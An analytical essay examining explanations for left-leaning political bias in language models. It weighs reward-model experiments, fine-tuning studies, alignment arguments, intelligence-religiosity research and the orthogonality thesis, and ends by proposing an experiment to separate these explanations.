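This argument has three premises: training makes models more accurate, the evidence supports the left on some political disputes (such as whether people are warming the climate), and the evidence supports the right on fewer. If all three are true, a more accurate model will lean further left without anyone intending it.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested the idea on reward models, which score text instead of answering questions. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning statement calls for less regulation to encourage innovation and growth.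 A reward model leans left if it gives the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

Three existing reward models trained on human preferences all leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but the models also differed in training data and method. People who rate answers reward politeness and helpfulness as well as accuracy, so this result doesn't show that rewarding accuracy caused the lean.

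The researchers therefore trained their own reward models only on true and false statements. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers from language models, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each example paired a true statement with a false one, and the models learned to score the true one higher.

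In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the left-leaning political statements then received the higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size. Gurgurov and colleagues, among others, report a similar trend in chat models. The Pythia models allow a much cleaner comparison across sizes because they share their pretraining text and learned from the same truth data.

The comparison between model sizes is still imperfect, because Fulay and colleagues adjusted all the parameters of the smallest model but only a small set of added parameters in the other two. The gap between the average scores for left-leaning and right-leaning statements may also grow because a larger model spreads all its scores more widely. If the typical difference between any two statements' scores doubles, the left-right gap doubles too, even if the model favours the left no more consistently.

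### Political content and style

To check whether the truth datasets contained political content, the researchers searched them for political keywords and read the matches. About 2 per cent of the dataset of misleading questions was political, as was less than 1 per cent of each of the others. One example was a question about the main cause of recent global warming, for which the correct answer was human actions. The researchers removed all the political examples before training the models, so explicit political content is unlikely to explain the result.

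Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose the word "not" is more common in false statements than in true ones, and in right-leaning statements than in left-leaning ones. A model that learned to give lower scores to statements containing "not" would look left-wing even if it had learned nothing about politics. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple classifier that uses only single words and two- or three-word phrases.

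The classifier showed the same leftward pattern when trained on the machine-written facts, so style probably explains the lean there. On the other three collections, its results had no clear relationship to the models' lean. Without the machine-written facts, at least eight of the remaining nine combinations leaned left. Word choice therefore can't explain most of the result, but a model with billions of parameters can also respond to tone, which counting short phrases doesn't measure.

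GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more convincingly than the right-leaning ones. When a small Gemma model classified them, it gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, and the right-leaning ones an average probability of 0.65 of being conservative.

### Facts and values

The results by topic are the main problem for the argument from truth. The table shows the score for right-leaning statements minus the score for left-leaning ones, calculated by adding each topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression to the overall coefficient. A negative number means the models favoured the left. The two columns use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

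| Topic | Models trained on true and false statements | Models trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Death penalty | 0.15 | −0.48 |

If knowing the facts caused the lean, it should be strongest where the evidence is clearest. The evidence is clearest on climate change, yet the truth-trained models' lean was more than three times as large on labour unions. The debate about unions depends partly on facts about wages and employment, but also on how much weight one gives to workers, owners and customers. Whether same-sex couples should be able to marry depends even less on facts. The models favoured the right on the death penalty, where no fact settles whether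 an execution can be just.

The link between ordinary true statements and political values must therefore come from something other than factual knowledge, possibly the pretraining text. Ceron and colleagues found far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia. A reward model that learns to give higher scores to statements common in its pretraining text would score both common facts and common opinions highly.

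A model may also infer what kind of person would write its training examples and then express that person's other opinions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found such an effect in GPT-4.1. They wrote right-leaning and left-leaning answers to the same 200 economics questions, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model right on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while training on the left-leaning ones moved it left. Training on a set of 100 conversations about music had similar effects, depending on whether the answers suggested a conservative country fan or a progressive indie listener.

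The shift also appeared when the model had to choose between two fixed answers, so it doesn't depend on another model's judgment. Answers to questions without political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Even the answers meant to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right of where it started.

Defensible claims can therefore move a model either way, depending on the claims. Fulay and colleagues' models may have taken on the politics typical of people who write encyclopedias and science questions. Training reward models on true and false statements about farming, hunting or scripture would test this directly. If truth itself produces the leftward lean, it should appear here too, but if the lean comes from the kind of writer a model imagines behind the statements, it should be weaker or to the right. Nobody appears to have tried this, or to have repeated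 the original experiment on models newer than Pythia.

### The argument from alignment

Developers often say that post-training aims to make a model harmless, helpful and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained this way must lean left. In practice, avoiding harm means refusing to produce hate speech, harassment or content that excludes people, and correcting for historical prejudice. These are also progressive aims. Being honest means following the evidence and expert consensus, which the far right more often rejects on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues to support the point about honesty.

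Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. A model that gave false claims the same weight as true ones would be less honest, even though it might look more neutral.

The argument is convincing on some issues. An assistant that won't insult ethnic minorities or deny that vaccines work will disagree with some people on the far right, and few developers would want to change that. But such an assistant need not favour higher taxes or stronger unions. In Fulay and colleagues' experiments, both the truth-trained and the preference-trained models slightly favoured the right on taxation.

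Conservatives can also accept the same goals and apply them differently. Many understand fairness as people receiving what they have earned, which can count against redistribution. Opponents of abortion regard it as a serious harm, and the right-leaning statement on abortion in Fulay and colleagues' data describes it as taking a human life. An assistant that accepted this premise would discourage abortion to be harmless. Whether the goal of harmlessness leads to a left-leaning answer therefore depends on prior judgments about who can be harmed and what counts as harm.

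Hagendorff acknowledges that alignment guidelines don't tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, and that a "right-wing alignment" might include them. But if developers could have included these values, the lean results from their choice of values and was not inevitable. Some developers have deliberately moved their models to the right. Saying that such models are no longer properly aligned would make the claim that the lean is inevitable true by definition, so no model could count as evidence against it.

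Well-made reward models don't always prefer the progressive answer either. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) gave reward models a short context followed by either a stereotypical or an anti-stereotypical sentence. Leading models preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. Across 24 models, those with higher scores on a standard quality benchmark were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was negative (−0.37), but weak enough to be chance. Hagendorff's argument should work best for bias against social groups, yet these results are mixed.

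Hagendorff also assumes that the lean enters during post-training, partly because of Faulborn and colleagues' questionnaire results for base models, which are weak evidence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the effects of a model's earlier training can persist through identical preference training. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings, then had them score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

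The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference existed in the original base models. The gap narrowed early in training but then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen-based models and the other two. Harmlessness training may therefore produce different values in different models, which is hard to reconcile with the lean being inevitable. However, achievement and relationships do not correspond neatly to right and left.

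### Intelligence and religion in people

People who attribute the lean to intelligence often argue by analogy that more intelligent models should be less religious because more intelligent people are, on average. *The relation between intelligence and religiosity* (Zuckerman et al., 2013) combined 63 studies and found an average correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and the strength of religious belief among students and the general population. The correlation was weaker for religious behaviour, such as going to church, and for people below college age.

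Later analyses with more data found a smaller effect. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2022) covered more than 200,000 people in 105 samples and found a correlation between intelligence and religiosity of −0.14 overall, or −0.17 for beliefs alone. *The negative intelligence-religiosity link may be differentiated according to cognitive test g-loadings* (Dürlinger and Pietschnig, 2026) again found −0.14, in 126 samples. One correction for missing studies reduced this to −0.08, although several other methods showed no sign of missing studies and gave about −0.17.

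A correlation of −0.14 means that intelligence accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in religiosity, so it predicts poorly whether someone believes in God. If researchers split a population in half by intelligence and again by religiosity, and both were normally distributed, about 46 per cent of the more intelligent half would be in the more religious half, compared with 54 per cent of the less intelligent half.

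Education might explain the correlation, since schooling could both improve test scores and weaken faith. But in the 2022 analysis, holding education constant changed the correlation only from −0.17 to −0.15. Holding constant how far people reason analytically instead of trusting their intuition weakened it more, to −0.09. However, tests of analytic thinking also partly measure ability, so this doesn't show that thinking style is the cause.

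Most of the samples came from Western, mainly Christian countries, especially the United States. This matters because one explanation Zuckerman and colleagues offer is that intelligent people conform less, which would make them less religious where religion is the norm, but not necessarily in a secular society. Another is that intelligence provides some of what religion provides, such as self-control and a sense of security, so intelligent people need religion less.

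Neither explanation applies easily to a language model. A model learns by predicting what people have written, which is closer to conformity than to independence, and we have no reason to think it turns to religion for comfort. The remaining explanation, that analytic thinking undermines religious belief, could apply. However, Kim and colleagues shifted small models' religious answers with little effect on their reasoning scores.

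Hagendorff cites studies in which liberals did better than conservatives on tasks that reward questioning one's first intuition. But an average difference between groups of people does not show what a different kind of system would conclude.

### Moral convergence and the orthogonality thesis

A philosophical version of the argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, rather than on human averages. If so, better reasoners should discover more of these truths, much as better mathematicians prove more theorems, and their moral views should converge. Supporters point to the gradual extension of moral concern from the tribe to all people and, for some, to animals. They argue that someone who defends their own interests with reasons will find it hard to explain why the same reasons don't apply to a stranger.

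Even if moral truths exist and reasoning can find them, reasoning would lead to secular or liberal values only if those truths are secular and liberal. Many moral realists think they are not. Catholic philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, for example, hold that reason supports both the existence of God and a conservative sexual ethic. If they are right, a more intelligent model should become more religious. Convergence would therefore lead capable models to similar values, but those values need not be secular or liberal.

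The best-known opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A system could excel at all three and use them only to make as many paperclips as possible. Moral realism does not rule this out, because a system might know what is right without being motivated to do it.

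The orthogonality thesis is a weaker reply to claims about a model's questionnaire answers than to claims about its goals. If moral truths exist, a knowledgeable and honest model might report them when asked, whatever its goals are. The thesis also concerns what is possible rather than what is likely. It counts against the claim that intelligence inevitably makes models more liberal, but it is compatible with a strong tendency for models trained on human writing to become so.

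The experiments with GPT-4.1 are consistent with the thesis, at least for the model's answers. Graham and colleagues moved the model's politics in opposite directions while its accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original. A believer in moral convergence could object that school mathematics is not moral reasoning, and that training had prevented the model from reaching its own conclusions.

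If intelligence makes values converge, larger models from different families should also become more alike. The evidence conflicts. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models ranked outcomes more similarly, but Christian and colleagues found a difference between Gemma and Llama that grew with size. They compared chat versions of the two families, from 1B to 70B, on the probability of answering "Freedom" or "Love" when asked for the greatest thing ever. If p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's, the word's score is

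½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, so it was relatively more typical of Llama. The gap between the two scores generally widened as either model got larger.

Part of this growth could come from larger models being more decisive. Suppose a small Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5 per cent and a small Llama gives it 20 per cent. The score is 0.125 × ln 4, or 0.17. If a larger Gemma gives it 10 per cent and a larger Llama 40 per cent, the score doubles to 0.35, even though Llama is still four times as likely as Gemma to give this answer. The result is therefore better evidence that differences between families persist in larger models than that those differences grow.

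### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The ideal experiment would start with base models of several sizes, perhaps from 1B to 70B parameters, trained on the same ordinary text. Researchers would then train a second series of the same sizes on a version of that text in which religious and conservative documents replace the secular and left-leaning ones. Few documents in pretraining collections lean left or right, so replacing them should have little effect on capability. Every model would then receive the same post-training in being harmless, helpful and honest, using examples that avoid politics and religion.

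The researchers would test each model before and after post-training, with separate questions about facts and values. They would also need the usual reversed statements and reordered options. The explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the lean | As base models grow | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Each series moves towards the views that are common in its own text | The two series still differ |
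| Truth | Both series move towards the evidence on factual questions, including where it favours the right, with no shared trend on values | The pattern on factual questions remains |
| Alignment | No shared trend | Both series lean left |
| Intelligence | Both series become more secular and liberal, even on questions of value | The shared trend remains |

The lean could have more than one cause. For instance, as models get larger, both series might move closer to the evidence on climate change while diverging from each other on abortion.

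Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Fulay and colleagues gave three sizes of Pythia the same further training, but all three had the same pretraining text. Christian and colleagues gave different base models identical preference training, but their main comparison used only 2B and 3B models, and they could not control the pretraining text.

Even if both series in the full experiment became more liberal as they grew, the cause could be the documents they share, because a novel or textbook that nobody would label political may take equality between men and women for granted. Ruling this out would require a third series trained on text from another period or culture. This is feasible, since Talkie was trained on text from before 1931, but measuring a trend with size would require several such models of different sizes.
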